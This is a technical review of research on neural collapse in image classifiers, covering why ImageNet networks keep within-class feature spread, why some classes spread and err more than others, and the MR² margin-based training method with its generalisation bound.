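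*Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares two ResNet-152 networks, one trained with random horizontal flips and one without. The network trained with flips didn't reach 100% accuracy, and its features showed no collapse, even though flipping is one of the mildest augmentations. But the two networks differ both in their training images and in whether they fit them. The flips may have prevented collapse directly, or only by keeping the network out of the terminal phase.

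The evidence in this comparison is also visual, from UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and mainly preserves which points are neighbours. UMAP can show tight, separate clusters even when the covariance ratio is high, because 1,000 classes can be well separated even at a ratio of 1. In *Hypernym Bias*, for example, some UMAP pictures appear to show collapse, while the curves for ImageNet show "only moderate convergence".

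Zhu and colleagues' MNIST run suggests that augmentation doesn't prevent collapse when the network can fit the altered images. Their default recipe includes random crops and flips, and if the MNIST run used them, its features collapsed almost completely despite augmentation.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If the ImageNet training set has the same error rate as the checked sample of test images, about one label in 300 is wrong. The mislabelled images can't add much to the spread directly. They add about 0.007 to the plain variance ratio if the network leaves them with their true class, and nothing if it puts them with their labelled class. Wrong labels could matter more if fitting them also scattered the correctly labelled images.

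Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied this effect. They took two classes at a time from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and corrupted between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels. They then trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units each for 200 epochs, and recorded two quantities:

- **Memorisation:** the distance from the features of each corrupted training image to the mean features of unseen images of its true class, added up over all corrupted images. It is large when the network has moved these images far from where they would naturally go.
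- **Dilation:** the covariance ratio on unseen images.

The square root of dilation rose roughly in proportion to memorisation when memorisation was not large. Nguyen and colleagues explain that mislabelled images resemble the images of their true class, so a network can separate the two only by mapping similar images to distant points. This makes the network less consistent on other images too.

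They turned this observation into a two-class model. The class means are a distance D apart, a share η of the labels is wrong, and r is the standard deviation of the correctly labelled images' features. The model assumes that moving the mislabelled images a distance m from the mean of their true class requires

ηm ≤ kr/D,

where k is a constant that depends on the network. To move them all the way to the class on their label, the network needs r = ηD²/k. With D = 1, η = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the spread r would be 0.2. With no spread at all, the mislabelled images couldn't leave their true class. The lowest loss is a compromise between the two, so some spread remains even at the minimum.

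Nguyen and colleagues measured dilation on unseen images, where complete collapse isn't expected anyway. They acknowledge that a network can partly undo the dilation of its training features by memorising correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones. They also mention that *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* found that large networks collapse on their training images even when all the labels are random. This counts against label noise as a cause of incomplete collapse on training images, because a small share of wrong labels is unlikely to stop a network that is large enough to collapse on random ones.

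Ambiguity may matter more than plain error on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their model also covers classes with similar images, because the features of such classes are drawn towards each other. Similar dog breeds fit this description well, but the experiments don't test the argument on ImageNet.

### Earlier layers may move features only part of the way

The last few layers of a network receive features that earlier layers have already computed. If these are widely scattered, a few more layers may be unable to gather them into a point. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, add this restriction to the unconstrained features model. They minimise

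(1/2N)‖WH − Y‖² + (λ_W/2C)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2N)‖H‖² + (β/2N)‖H − H₀‖².

The first term is the squared error between the scores and their targets in Y, and the next two are the usual penalties. The last term is a new penalty that grows as the final features H move away from H₀, a fixed matrix of features from an earlier layer. A large β represents a short, simple stretch of network between the two layers. Without the last term, the features can again take any values.

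The slope with respect to every feature vector is zero at the minimum, which shows what happens to the spread. If h₀ is an image's starting vector and μ₀ the starting mean of its class, then

h − μ_c = β(WᵀW + (λ_H + β)I)⁻¹(h₀ − μ₀).

Each deviation from the class mean is therefore multiplied by β/(β + λ_H + ω) along a direction in which WᵀW has eigenvalue ω. This factor is below 1 whenever there is a feature penalty or the classifier uses the direction, but it is positive for any positive β, so the spread shrinks without vanishing.

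For example, if β is 9 and λ_H + ω is 1, each deviation keeps 90% of its length. After 20 such layers, 12% of the original deviation would remain. In a direction that does not affect the classifier's output, ω is zero, so only the feature penalty shrinks the deviation. With λ_H = 0.01, the deviation keeps 99.9% of its length.

This calculation doesn't cover the distances between class means, which could also shrink. Tirer and colleagues prove that the plain variance ratio falls too. They follow the features along a path of steepest descent, with the classifier always the best one for the current features, and show that the ratio strictly decreases until it reaches zero. A large β corresponds to a short first step along this path, so the final features have a lower ratio than the starting features but are not fully collapsed.

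They also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, up to ten hidden layers, and froze each layer before adding the next. Both the covariance ratio and the plain variance ratio fell as they added layers. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which collapse needed only the shallow layers on simple datasets but the full network on complex ones. Perhaps ImageNet networks have too few layers to collapse fully.

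If so, deeper networks should end up with less spread. But the 2020 ImageNet networks included one with 152 layers and one with 201, and Papyan and colleagues don't single out either for how completely it collapsed. The result on random labels is again hard to explain this way, because gathering unrelated images at one point requires moving their features a long way. The model is also hard to test on real networks, because nobody can measure β in a trained ResNet and H₀ changes during ordinary training. Almost any amount of leftover spread would therefore fit some value of β.

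The argument by Súkeník and colleagues about two-layer blocks leads to a similar conclusion. With constant weight decay, the last small movement of the features toward their class means increases the weight penalty more than it reduces the loss. Under either argument, some spread would remain even after unlimited training.

### When the data decide

Hong and Ling's *Beyond Unconstrained Features* asks which datasets allow collapse at all. For a two-layer network with ReLU activations and no biases, the answer depends on a simple condition. For every class c there must be a vector v_c such that

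v_c · x = 1 for every training image x of class c, and v_c · x ≤ 0 for every other training image.

A hidden unit with these weights outputs exactly 1 for class c and 0 for all other classes, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If no such vectors exist, the minimum isn't collapsed, no matter how wide the network is.

This condition rules out any dataset whose classes can't be separated by flat boundaries in the raw pixels. Except in special cases, it also rules out datasets with fewer pixel values per image than images per class. MNIST has 784 pixel values per image and about 6,000 images per class, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072 and 5,000. Two-layer networks therefore shouldn't collapse on either dataset. But deeper networks come very close to collapse on MNIST, so the condition is too strict to explain why deep networks behave differently on MNIST and ImageNet.

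Hong and Ling's results for artificial data are more suggestive. They draw each class from a Gaussian cloud around its own centre and prove that collapse is possible with high probability if the noise is small enough and the data have enough dimensions. The noise limit in the theorem is proportional to the smallest singular value of the matrix of class centres, which is close to zero if two centres nearly coincide. The limit also shrinks roughly like 1/√((C − 1) ln N), where C is the number of classes and N is the total number of images. With 1,280 images per class and the same smallest singular value, the limit for 1,000 classes is about one-thirteenth of the limit for ten. This fits the idea that many similar classes hinder collapse. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so noisier data might collapse too.

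Adding a third layer makes collapse always possible if the first layer is wide enough and no two training images point in the same direction. The required width grows at least as fast as N ln N, where N is the number of training images. For ImageNet, N ln N is about 18 million. The width must be larger still when images are nearly parallel, so difficult data require a larger network but do not rule out collapse.

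These results concern the minimum of a loss with an explicit feature penalty, not what training reaches. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) covers training itself, but for "orthogonally separable" data, in which two images of the same class always have a positive inner product and two images of different classes never do. Photographs don't meet this condition. Their pixel values are never negative, so almost any two photographs have a positive inner product, including two from different classes.

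### Many classes and few feature dimensions

A network with too few feature dimensions can't form a simplex frame, but it can still collapse each class to a point. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* demonstrates this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 that has only ten last-layer features. The experiment fixed all feature and weight vectors at length 1 and divided the scores by a constant, the temperature, before softmax. The covariance ratio approached zero at low temperatures.

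The class means formed a different arrangement, which the paper calls a softmax code. In this arrangement, the points lie on a sphere, and the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others is as large as possible. Some pairs of classes must then be closer than others, and similar classes such as cat and dog are often neighbours.

A shortage of dimensions therefore explains a failure of NC2, not of NC1, and ImageNet ResNets have enough dimensions anyway.

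The number of classes could still make collapse slower on ImageNet without changing where it ends. At a covariance ratio of 1, ten classes still overlap, but 1,000 classes can be so far apart that the loss is already close to zero. The gradients are then tiny, so the remaining spread may shrink very slowly.

### Weight decay, optimisers and other settings

Both theory and experiments on small datasets connect weight decay with collapse. Tirer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay of 0.0005 and compared it with versions in which they doubled weight decay or set it to zero, either in the last layer only or in all earlier layers. Every version reached zero training error at about epoch 40. Changing weight decay in the earlier layers had the larger effect, with features ending up further from collapse when it was removed and closer when it was doubled.

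Unless the learning rates were very different, weaker weight decay can't explain why the covariance ratio ended above 1 for the 2020 ImageNet networks and near 0.0001 for the MNIST ones. Weaker weight decay slows collapse, and the ImageNet networks had one-fifth of the weight decay used on the other datasets. But they also received about five times as many updates as the MNIST networks, so weight decay multiplied by the number of updates comes to about 70 in both cases.

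How an optimiser applies weight decay also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained small ResNet and VGG networks almost 3,900 times on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They distinguish two kinds of weight decay. Coupled decay adds the penalty to the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, as in Adam. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights in a separate step, as in AdamW, the usual choice for transformers.

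On Fashion-MNIST, with otherwise similar settings, the covariance ratio ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW doesn't produce neural collapse. In support, they prove that for a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the classifier's weight vectors don't sum to zero under decoupled weight decay, so NC2 and NC3 can't both hold.

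The proof does not extend this conclusion to NC1, and only some of the experiments do. For each optimiser, Zhao and colleagues also took the runs with more than 99% training accuracy and picked the one with the best alignment between weights and class means. The covariance ratio in these runs was 0.01 with AdamW and 0.04 with Adam. AdamW can therefore cluster each class's features tightly even when other parts of neural collapse do not occur.

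Label smoothing should reduce spread rather than cause it. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value and shares the rest among all classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the loss on an image is lowest when the correct class's score is 9.1 above every other score. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as this gap grows, so images of the same class can have very different gaps with almost no loss, whereas smoothing gives them all the same target gap. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, smoothing also leads to less memorisation and less dilation when label noise is low.

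There is less evidence on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs across a batch of images. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Pan and Cao that links batch normalisation and weight decay to collapse, but they say its theory covers only nearly optimal solutions of simplified models. All these experiments used small datasets, so they show that training choices can change the spread but don't establish that those choices explain it on ImageNet.

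### Is task hardness the explanation?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and ImageNet to task hardness and practical regularisation. They use "hardness" to mean the number of classes, the number of images and the complexity of the visual concepts, and "practical regularisation" to mean early stopping and strong augmentation.

The difference in spread between the MNIST and ImageNet runs could come from dataset hardness, incomplete training or both. The runs share a training recipe, but a ResNet-18 can easily fit every MNIST digit, even after small alterations, while a network trained on augmented ImageNet photographs usually still makes training errors when training stops. If so, the MNIST run is in the terminal phase and the ImageNet run isn't. Cui and colleagues, whose earlier study supplied the ImageNet spread ratio, may also have trained their network differently.

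The 2020 experiments are better evidence for hardness, because all the networks reached the terminal phase without augmentation. But the ImageNet and MNIST networks differed in depth, weight decay and training time, as well as in the data. Practical regularisation can explain some of the spread in today's networks, but not the ratio above 1 in the 2020 networks.

The spread may persist on a hard dataset because the dataset slows training, because some photographs are ambiguous, or because the layers can't move the features far enough. If the dataset only slows training, NC1 could still hold in the limit. If ambiguity or the limits of the layers are responsible, the spread would remain however long training lasted.

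### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could use ImageNet itself to control for hardness by training one network on 100 of its dog breeds and another on 100 unrelated classes, with 600 images per class in both. The two training sets would have the same number of classes, number of images and image size, and would differ mainly in how similar the classes are. Each would have a tenth as many images as the 2020 ImageNet training set, which would make long training runs practical.

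Both networks should first train without augmentation until they classify every training image correctly, and then continue for at least ten times as long. The learning rate should stay constant for long stretches, so that a flat curve isn't just the result of smaller updates. The researchers should measure spread on the plain training images, separately inside and outside the span of the class means. They could then change one thing at a time.

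| Change | Cause it tests | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train ten times longer again | Early stopping | The spread keeps falling towards zero |
| Add 1, 8 or 64 fixed altered copies of each photograph, and train until the network fits them all | Augmentation | More copies leave more spread even with no training errors |
| Remove photographs whose labels people dispute, and compare with removing as many at random | Wrong or ambiguous labels | Only removing the disputed photographs reduces the spread |
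| Shuffle all the labels | Limited movement of features | The shuffled classes fit but stay widely scattered |
| Use 10, 50 or 100 unrelated classes | Number of classes | The spread grows with the number of classes |
| Vary weight decay and the optimiser | Training settings | The curves level off at different heights |

Fixed augmented copies matter because ordinary augmentation keeps producing new images, which makes it hard to tell whether the spread comes from extra variation or from a failure to fit. Comparisons should match runs by training loss as well as by number of updates, since training on a harder dataset may be at an earlier stage after the same number of updates.

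If the spread within the dog breeds took longer to fall than the spread within the unrelated classes but approached the same low value, similarity between classes would only delay collapse. If it instead levelled off at a higher value and stayed there over a long period at a constant learning rate, with no training errors, that would be direct evidence that hard data prevent NC1 in a standard network.

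## Why some classes spread more than others

On ImageNet, feature spread differs a good deal between classes, though short training or a poorly chosen optimiser might leave some in every class. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the classes with the most scattered features are also the ones networks most often get wrong. ImageNet has about the same number of training images for each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain this.

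### Accuracy gaps on balanced data

Cui and colleagues trained two ResNets on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They also trained the vision transformer ViT-B to fill in hidden parts of images, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs. They ranked the 1,000 classes by the ResNet-50's accuracy, divided them into easy, medium and hard thirds, and used the same thirds for all three networks.

| Network | Easy | Medium | Hard | All classes | Best class | Worst class |
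|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 77.8% | 100% | 16% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% | 79.4% | 100% | 16% |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 83.6% | 100% | 20% |

The ResNet-50 was most accurate on "ostrich" and least accurate on "screen". Chance explains part of the gap between easy and hard classes, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If every class had a true accuracy of 77.8%, ranking the classes by measured accuracy would still produce thirds averaging about 84%, 78% and 71%, a gap of 13 points between the top and bottom thirds. The actual gap is 34 points. The same thirds are also 26.5 points apart for ViT-B, whose accuracy was not used to rank the classes.

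Other datasets have similar gaps. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50's per-class accuracy ranged from 51% to 98%. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* adds five specialised datasets, including one of aircraft models. On the aircraft dataset, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 91.2% on its best class and 9.0% on its worst. Starting from ImageNet-trained weights raised the worst class to 39.3%.

Cui and colleagues then calculated how much the ResNet-50's features vary within each ImageNet class. The variance rises from the easy classes to the hard ones. They don't say whether they used training or validation images. They also didn't divide the variance by the length of the class mean or the distance between classes, so longer feature vectors in the hard classes would raise the variance too.

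This study shows the variance only as a curve, and its text doesn't include the spread ratio of 0.3285 that Zhu and colleagues attribute to it. The two papers share three authors, so Zhu and colleagues may have calculated the ratio from the same network.

### Features or classifier?

Accuracy often differs between classes when some have far more training images than others. The classifier then tends to have longer weight vectors for the common classes, which gives them higher scores, and rebalancing the classifier helps the rare classes. On ImageNet, however, Cui and colleagues found that the weight vectors already have nearly equal lengths.

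They next checked whether the weight vectors of hard classes lie too close to the others. For each class i, they calculated

(1/C) Σ_j cos(w_i, w_j),

where the sum includes the class itself. In a simplex frame this is zero for every class, because the vectors sum to zero. A lower value means larger angles. Most hard classes had lower values than the easy ones, so the hard classes have the larger separation angles.

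Zhu and colleagues cite this study as finding the opposite, that easy classes have larger angles. The measure's name may have caused the mistake, because Cui and colleagues call it the class mean angle even though it averages cosines, which fall as angles grow.

Whether hard classes have larger or smaller angles between their weight vectors and the others, the angles are unequal, so NC2 and NC3 can't both hold. This leaves unaffected the conclusion of Zhu and colleagues that ImageNet networks don't form a full simplex frame. The weight vectors of hard classes are further from the others on average, so crowding in the classifier doesn't explain the network's low accuracy on those classes.

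However, a class can have a large average angle to the 999 other classes and still be crowded by similar ones. Suppose the weight vectors of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds have a cosine of 0.3 with one another and −0.05 with all other classes, and the other classes have a cosine of 0.01 with one another. The measure is then −0.007 for each breed and 0.004 for every other class. The breeds have the larger average angle, yet each has 119 neighbours only 73 degrees away.

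Cui and colleagues attribute the larger angles to confusion between classes. When images of two classes look alike, cross-entropy pushes the two classes' weight vectors apart. If the features don't separate as well, accuracy stays low despite the wide angle.

They tested whether the features are at fault in two ways:

- **Nearest neighbours.** They discarded the classifier and gave each image the most common label among the 20 training images with the closest features. The gap between easy and hard classes remained.
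- **A fixed simplex classifier.** They trained ResNets whose classifier weights formed a simplex frame from the start and never changed. The gap remained here too.

The fixed classifier is the more informative test because the angles between its weight vectors were equal while the network learned its features, so unequal angles aren't needed to produce the accuracy gap. Cui and colleagues conclude that the cause is "problematic representation". But the tests don't distinguish poor features from images that no features could separate. If a photograph shows both a keyboard and a screen but has only one label, a perfect network could still give the wrong answer.

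### Prediction bias

Cui and colleagues also propose a mechanism to explain why hard classes have low accuracy. They define the prediction bias towards a class as the total probability that the network gives it on images of other classes. In ViT-B, this bias was greater towards harder classes. There was little bias on images of easy classes, but on images of hard classes the network was strongly biased towards other hard classes.

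They link this bias to accuracy with a short proof. The derivative of an image's loss with respect to the score of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 if the image belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. If these derivatives add up to zero over the training set at the end of training, then

probability given to k on its own images + probability given to k on other images = number of images in k.

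For example, if a class has 1,300 training images and the network gives them an average probability of 0.8 for the correct class, the first term is 1,040 and the second must be 260. When classes are equally large, a class with more stray probability always has less probability on its own images.

Cui and colleagues infer that hard classes have poor accuracy because false positives overwhelm their learning. The equation doesn't establish this causal direction, since it only describes a balance between two quantities once training has converged. Images that look alike could cause both the false positives and the poor accuracy. The equation also applies only to training images, and a fully collapsed network with high confidence would assign almost no probability to incorrect classes on those images.

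One of their own experiments gives the mechanism only modest support. If false positives drowned out the hard classes, giving those classes more weight in the loss should help them a lot. The extra weight raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on hard classes by at most 2.0 points, lowered it on easy classes by 1.4 points, and slightly reduced overall accuracy.

### Ostriches, velvet and images with several labels

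Cui and colleagues' examples suggest a simpler reason for both the wide spread and the errors. Their easy classes include ostriches, macaws and trilobites, which usually appear in simple scenes. Their hard classes include water jugs, screwdrivers and velvet. Photographs of velvet can show bags, or clothes for people or pets, so they have little in common except the fabric, and many resemble images from other classes.

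Part of the accuracy gap between classes arises because each image has only one label, even when several would be correct. ImageNet-ReaL relabels the validation set to accept several correct answers for an image. With these labels, the lowest accuracy of any class rises from 16% to 45%, still far below the best class's 100%.

### The spread in each direction

In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how far each class's features spread in different directions. A class's spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which are the variances of its features along a set of perpendicular directions.

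Kaushik and colleagues first worked out how spread leads to errors in a simple model, where a flat boundary separates two classes with Gaussian features. If the mean of a class lies a distance m from the boundary, and its features have standard deviation s perpendicular to the boundary, the error rate is Q(m/s), where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. With m = 1, the error rate is 2.3% when s is 0.5 and 15.9% when s is 1. Spread parallel to the boundary doesn't affect the error rate.

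In practice, training sets the boundary between two classes, so its position depends on both. In simulations with 1,000 training examples, Kaushik and colleagues scaled up all the eigenvalues of one class. Errors rose sharply in that class and less in the other, even though the other class's spread hadn't changed.

They examined 11 ImageNet networks, including ResNets, vision transformers and DenseNet. In each network, they correlated the accuracy of the 1,000 classes with each eigenvalue. The strongest correlation averaged −0.69, so the size of a single eigenvalue accounts for roughly half of the variation in accuracy between classes. Overall scale correlated with accuracy almost as strongly, but how quickly a class's eigenvalues decline had almost no relation to accuracy. The few largest eigenvalues were also weak predictors in most networks, so a class can apparently vary a lot in a few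 dominant directions without becoming much harder to recognise.

Kaushik and colleagues took these eigenvalues from validation images, where misclassifications are enough to create spread. If every image landed exactly on a point of a simplex frame with vectors of length 1, and the errors were distributed evenly, the error rates of Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50 would give a within-class variance of 0.13 for an average easy class and 0.65 for an average hard one. Misclassified images alone would then make hard classes look five times as spread out as easy ones.

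Comparing networks avoids some of this difficulty. Kaushik and colleagues measured spread on training images and asked whether a network does relatively better on the classes it spreads less than another network does. The difference was statistically significant for 98 of 110 ordered pairs of networks. Both networks process the same photographs, so differences in the photographs alone can't explain this result. But a network that handles a class badly could both scatter and misclassify its images.

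They also found that the accuracy ranking of classes depends on the network. Between an average pair of networks, 31% of classes moved by more than 100 places. Such a move can reflect a small difference in accuracy. In Cui and colleagues' results, 100 places near the middle of the ranking correspond to about 3.6 points, or two validation images.

These findings don't test NC1. Kaushik and colleagues avoided using training-set features that might have collapsed, because those would give misleading spectra. The findings also don't explain why training produces unequal spectra. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) lists other geometric properties that correlate with a class's accuracy, including the volume, curvature and number of dimensions of the region its images occupy, but it describes research on the root causes as limited.

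### Augmentation and weight decay affect classes differently

Some training choices help most classes but harm others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength, averaging each setting over 20 runs. Stronger crops, which could keep as little as 8% of a picture, raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

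Researchers explain that altering an image, for example by cropping it, may preserve the label in one class but not in another. A small crop of an object with a distinctive texture may still be recognisable, while a small crop of a gown may show only cloth. If the network fits crops of cloth with the label "gown", it learns the wrong label for real pictures that look like them.

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that random crops hurt about 12% of ImageNet classes, with no obvious pattern in their names. Accuracy on "cassette player" fell by 22 points.

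*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the affected classes are ambiguous, appear together in photographs or differ only in fine details. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points under the strongest crops compared with their best setting. With the ReaL labels, only 37 did, and no class lost more than 11 points. On barn spiders, the network had switched from one acceptable answer to another, and its accuracy by the ReaL labels was highest with the strongest crops.

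Some classes still lose accuracy after this correction. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a tight crop of a car can show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class drops. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the affected classes by not augmenting them, but this didn't work. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the augmentation of the classes that the network wrongly predicted, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5 points.

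Cui and colleagues report that augmentation makes accuracy more even across classes, which seems to conflict with these results. Three strong augmentations together raised ViT-B's accuracy by 4.7 points on hard classes and 1.4 on easy ones. But each figure is an average over a third of all classes, and a few classes can lose accuracy while the average rises. Easy classes also had little room to improve, and augmentation removed 23% of their errors, compared with only 13% of the errors in hard classes.

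Weight decay also affects classes unevenly, although it doesn't alter the images. Balestriero and colleagues tested, for each class, the hypothesis that weight decay improves accuracy. For the ResNet-50, they could reject it at the 95% confidence level for 30% of classes, compared with 4.5% for random crops. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the share for weight decay was 79%. Theory and small experiments link weight decay to tighter features, but Balestriero and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the features of these classes contracted as their accuracy fell.

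### Does spread cause the errors?

The evidence favours the explanation that varied images and overlapping labels cause both wide spread and low accuracy. Classes that are hard for a ResNet-50 are mostly also hard for ViT-B, although the two networks process images very differently. Accepting several labels per image as correct removes some of the worst failures. The experiment with cars and wheels is especially informative because Kirichenko and colleagues changed the overlap between classes and accuracy changed with it.

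Spread probably causes some errors itself. Testing this requires changing the spread while keeping the images the same. Zhu and colleagues did so with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, by adding a penalty on within-class spread to the ordinary loss. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.8% on hard classes and from 84.5% to 85.4% on easy ones, so the penalty removed about 5% of the errors in hard classes and 6% in easy ones. This suggests that spread contributes to errors in general, but not that it explains the gap between hard and easy classes. Han and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 is evidence against spread causing errors, since they kept features from clustering without any loss of accuracy.

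Under-fitting is harder to rule out. Hard classes may take longer to learn, and the features of training images that the network hasn't fitted yet would be scattered. Cui and colleagues' ViT-B, trained from scratch for 300 epochs, scored 64.8% on hard classes and 94.3% on easy ones. A version that apparently trained for less time scored 59.6% and 92.2%, so longer training seems to have narrowed the gap by only 3 points. In an ordinary ImageNet run by Zhu and colleagues, the difference in spread between easy and hard classes grew steadily during training. If the hard classes were only slower to collapse, that difference should eventually shrink. However, Zhu and colleagues plotted the spread without dividing it by feature length, so a general growth in feature length could also widen the difference.

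Accuracy on the training images of each class would help settle whether some classes spread more because the network under-fits them, but Cui and colleagues report class accuracy only on held-out images. If a network fitted the training images of velvet as completely as those of ostriches and the velvet features still spread more, under-fitting couldn't be the reason.

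## A generalisation bound and training method built on class spread

At ICLR 2026, Zhu and colleagues presented MR², a training method that uses the uneven spread of ImageNet classes. It separates some classes by wider score gaps than others and pulls together images of the same class that lie unusually far apart. They derive both parts from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error rate on new images that is calculated from the training set. If neural collapse were complete, the method would have little variation to use, because it would treat all classes the same once each had shrunk to a single feature vector of the same length.

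### Target margins

The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A photograph that scores 5 for "whippet", its true class, and 3 for the next-highest class has a margin of 2. The margin is negative when the model misclassifies the image.

Zhu and colleagues give each class k a target margin γ_k. Their margin loss is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 once the margin reaches γ_k. With a target of 4, the whippet photograph has a loss of 0.5. Every misclassified image has a loss of 1, so the average margin loss is never below the error rate.

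For training, they replace this with a smooth version of cross-entropy that divides every score difference by the target. If z_j is the score of class j, the loss on an image of class k is

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp((z_j − z_k)/γ_k)).

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one is ahead by 3. The loss is 0.049 if the target is 1 and 0.201 if it is 2. With a target of 2, the lead has to grow to 6 before the loss falls to 0.049, so training keeps widening the lead for longer.

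Dividing by a different number for each class amounts to giving each class its own softmax temperature. *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment* (2024) describes earlier work that used per-class temperatures for datasets with common and rare classes, which also occupy different amounts of feature space.

### The bound

The bound covers a linear classifier without biases, whose weight vectors have length at most Λ. With C equally large classes and N training images, it states that, with high probability,

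error rate ≤ (1/ln 2) × training loss + (4√2 ΛC/√N) × √(Σ_k a_k/γ_k²) + a remainder of order 1/√N,

where a_k = ‖μ_k‖² + s_k² is the squared length of the class mean plus the squared spread.

The first term comes from the smooth loss, which is never less than ln 2 times the margin loss. The second term, for complexity, limits how much of the classifier's success on the training images could be luck. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues replace the labels with random ones and ask how well the best classifier of this size could match them.

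The answer depends on the length of a sum over all training images, in which each image's feature vector is divided by its class's target and given a random sign. When the squared length of this sum is averaged over the signs, the products between different images vanish, leaving only the squared lengths of the individual terms. The feature vectors in class k have an average squared length of ‖μ_k‖² + s_k², by the same identity as in the proof of NC1.

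Classes with a large a_k therefore add more to the bound, and a larger target offsets this. But larger targets raise the training loss. Zhu and colleagues fix the average target and look for the best way to set the target for each class.

### The cube-root rule

The target margins γ_k are chosen to minimise Σ_k a_k/γ_k² while Σ_k γ_k stays constant. Raising one γ_k by a small amount ε lowers the first sum by about 2a_kε/γ_k³. If this decrease were larger for one class than for another, moving some margin from the second class to the first would lower the sum. At the minimum, a_k/γ_k³ must therefore be the same for all classes, so γ_k is proportional to the cube root of a_k.

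For two classes with a = 1 and a = 8 and an average target of 1.5, the rule gives targets of 1 and 2. The sum is then 1/1 + 8/4 = 3, compared with 9/2.25 = 4 when both targets are 1.5. The bound contains the square root of the sum, so the complexity term is 13% lower than with equal targets.

During training, Zhu and colleagues keep running averages of the squared mean length and squared spread of each class and use them to recompute the targets. They try average targets of 1, 2 and 3. They don't set the targets by gradient descent, because it could lower the loss on correctly classified images just by shrinking the targets.

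Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) had already set margins from a bound in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. They derived margins for two separable classes of unequal size and extended the rule to many classes. Their margins are proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training images in the class, so rare classes get larger margins. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, proved a bound almost identical to the one above and used the same form of loss. Their margin rule also has a cube root, but it includes the class size and uses the longest feature vector in each class, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the average squared length.

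The two earlier rules favour opposite classes. If one class has 16 times as many images as another, Cao and colleagues give the rare class twice the margin of the common one. Cortes and colleagues give the common class 2.5 times the margin of the rare one, because they minimise the error over all images rather than the average error over classes. Yet in their experiments on an artificially unbalanced version of Tiny ImageNet, both methods were more accurate than ordinary cross-entropy, at 52.0% and 53.5% against 51.2%. A method's gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the bound that inspired it.

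### Pulling features together, up to a point

The second part of MR² acts on the features directly. For an image with features h, the extra loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(‖h − h′‖² − 2s̄)),

where the sum runs over the features h′ of the other training images of the same class, and s̄ is the squared spread averaged over all classes. Zhu and colleagues multiply this loss by a constant and add it to the first one.

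The tolerated squared distance is 2s̄ because the squared distance between two randomly chosen images of class k averages 2s_k². With a single partner image, a squared distance 3 above the tolerance gives a loss of 3.05, and one 3 below it gives a loss of 0.05. The loss pulls distant pairs together much more strongly than close ones. Classes with more than average spread have more distant pairs, so the loss acts mostly on them.

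The tolerance follows the current average spread, though, so if the pull makes the classes more compact, the tolerance shrinks too. Nothing in the formula prevents each class's features from contracting to a single point.

### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested MR² on networks trained from scratch and on pre-trained networks. On ImageNet, the pre-trained networks were MoCo v2 (trained without labels), CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures). Each cell shows accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, then with MR².

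| Network | All classes | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 from scratch | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.5 → 89.9 | 52.6 → 55.9 |
| ImageNet, MoCo v2 ResNet-50, frozen features | 71.1 → 72.4 | 89.0 → 89.6 | 50.7 → 52.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 75.2 → 76.9 | 91.1 → 91.5 | 56.4 → 59.6 |
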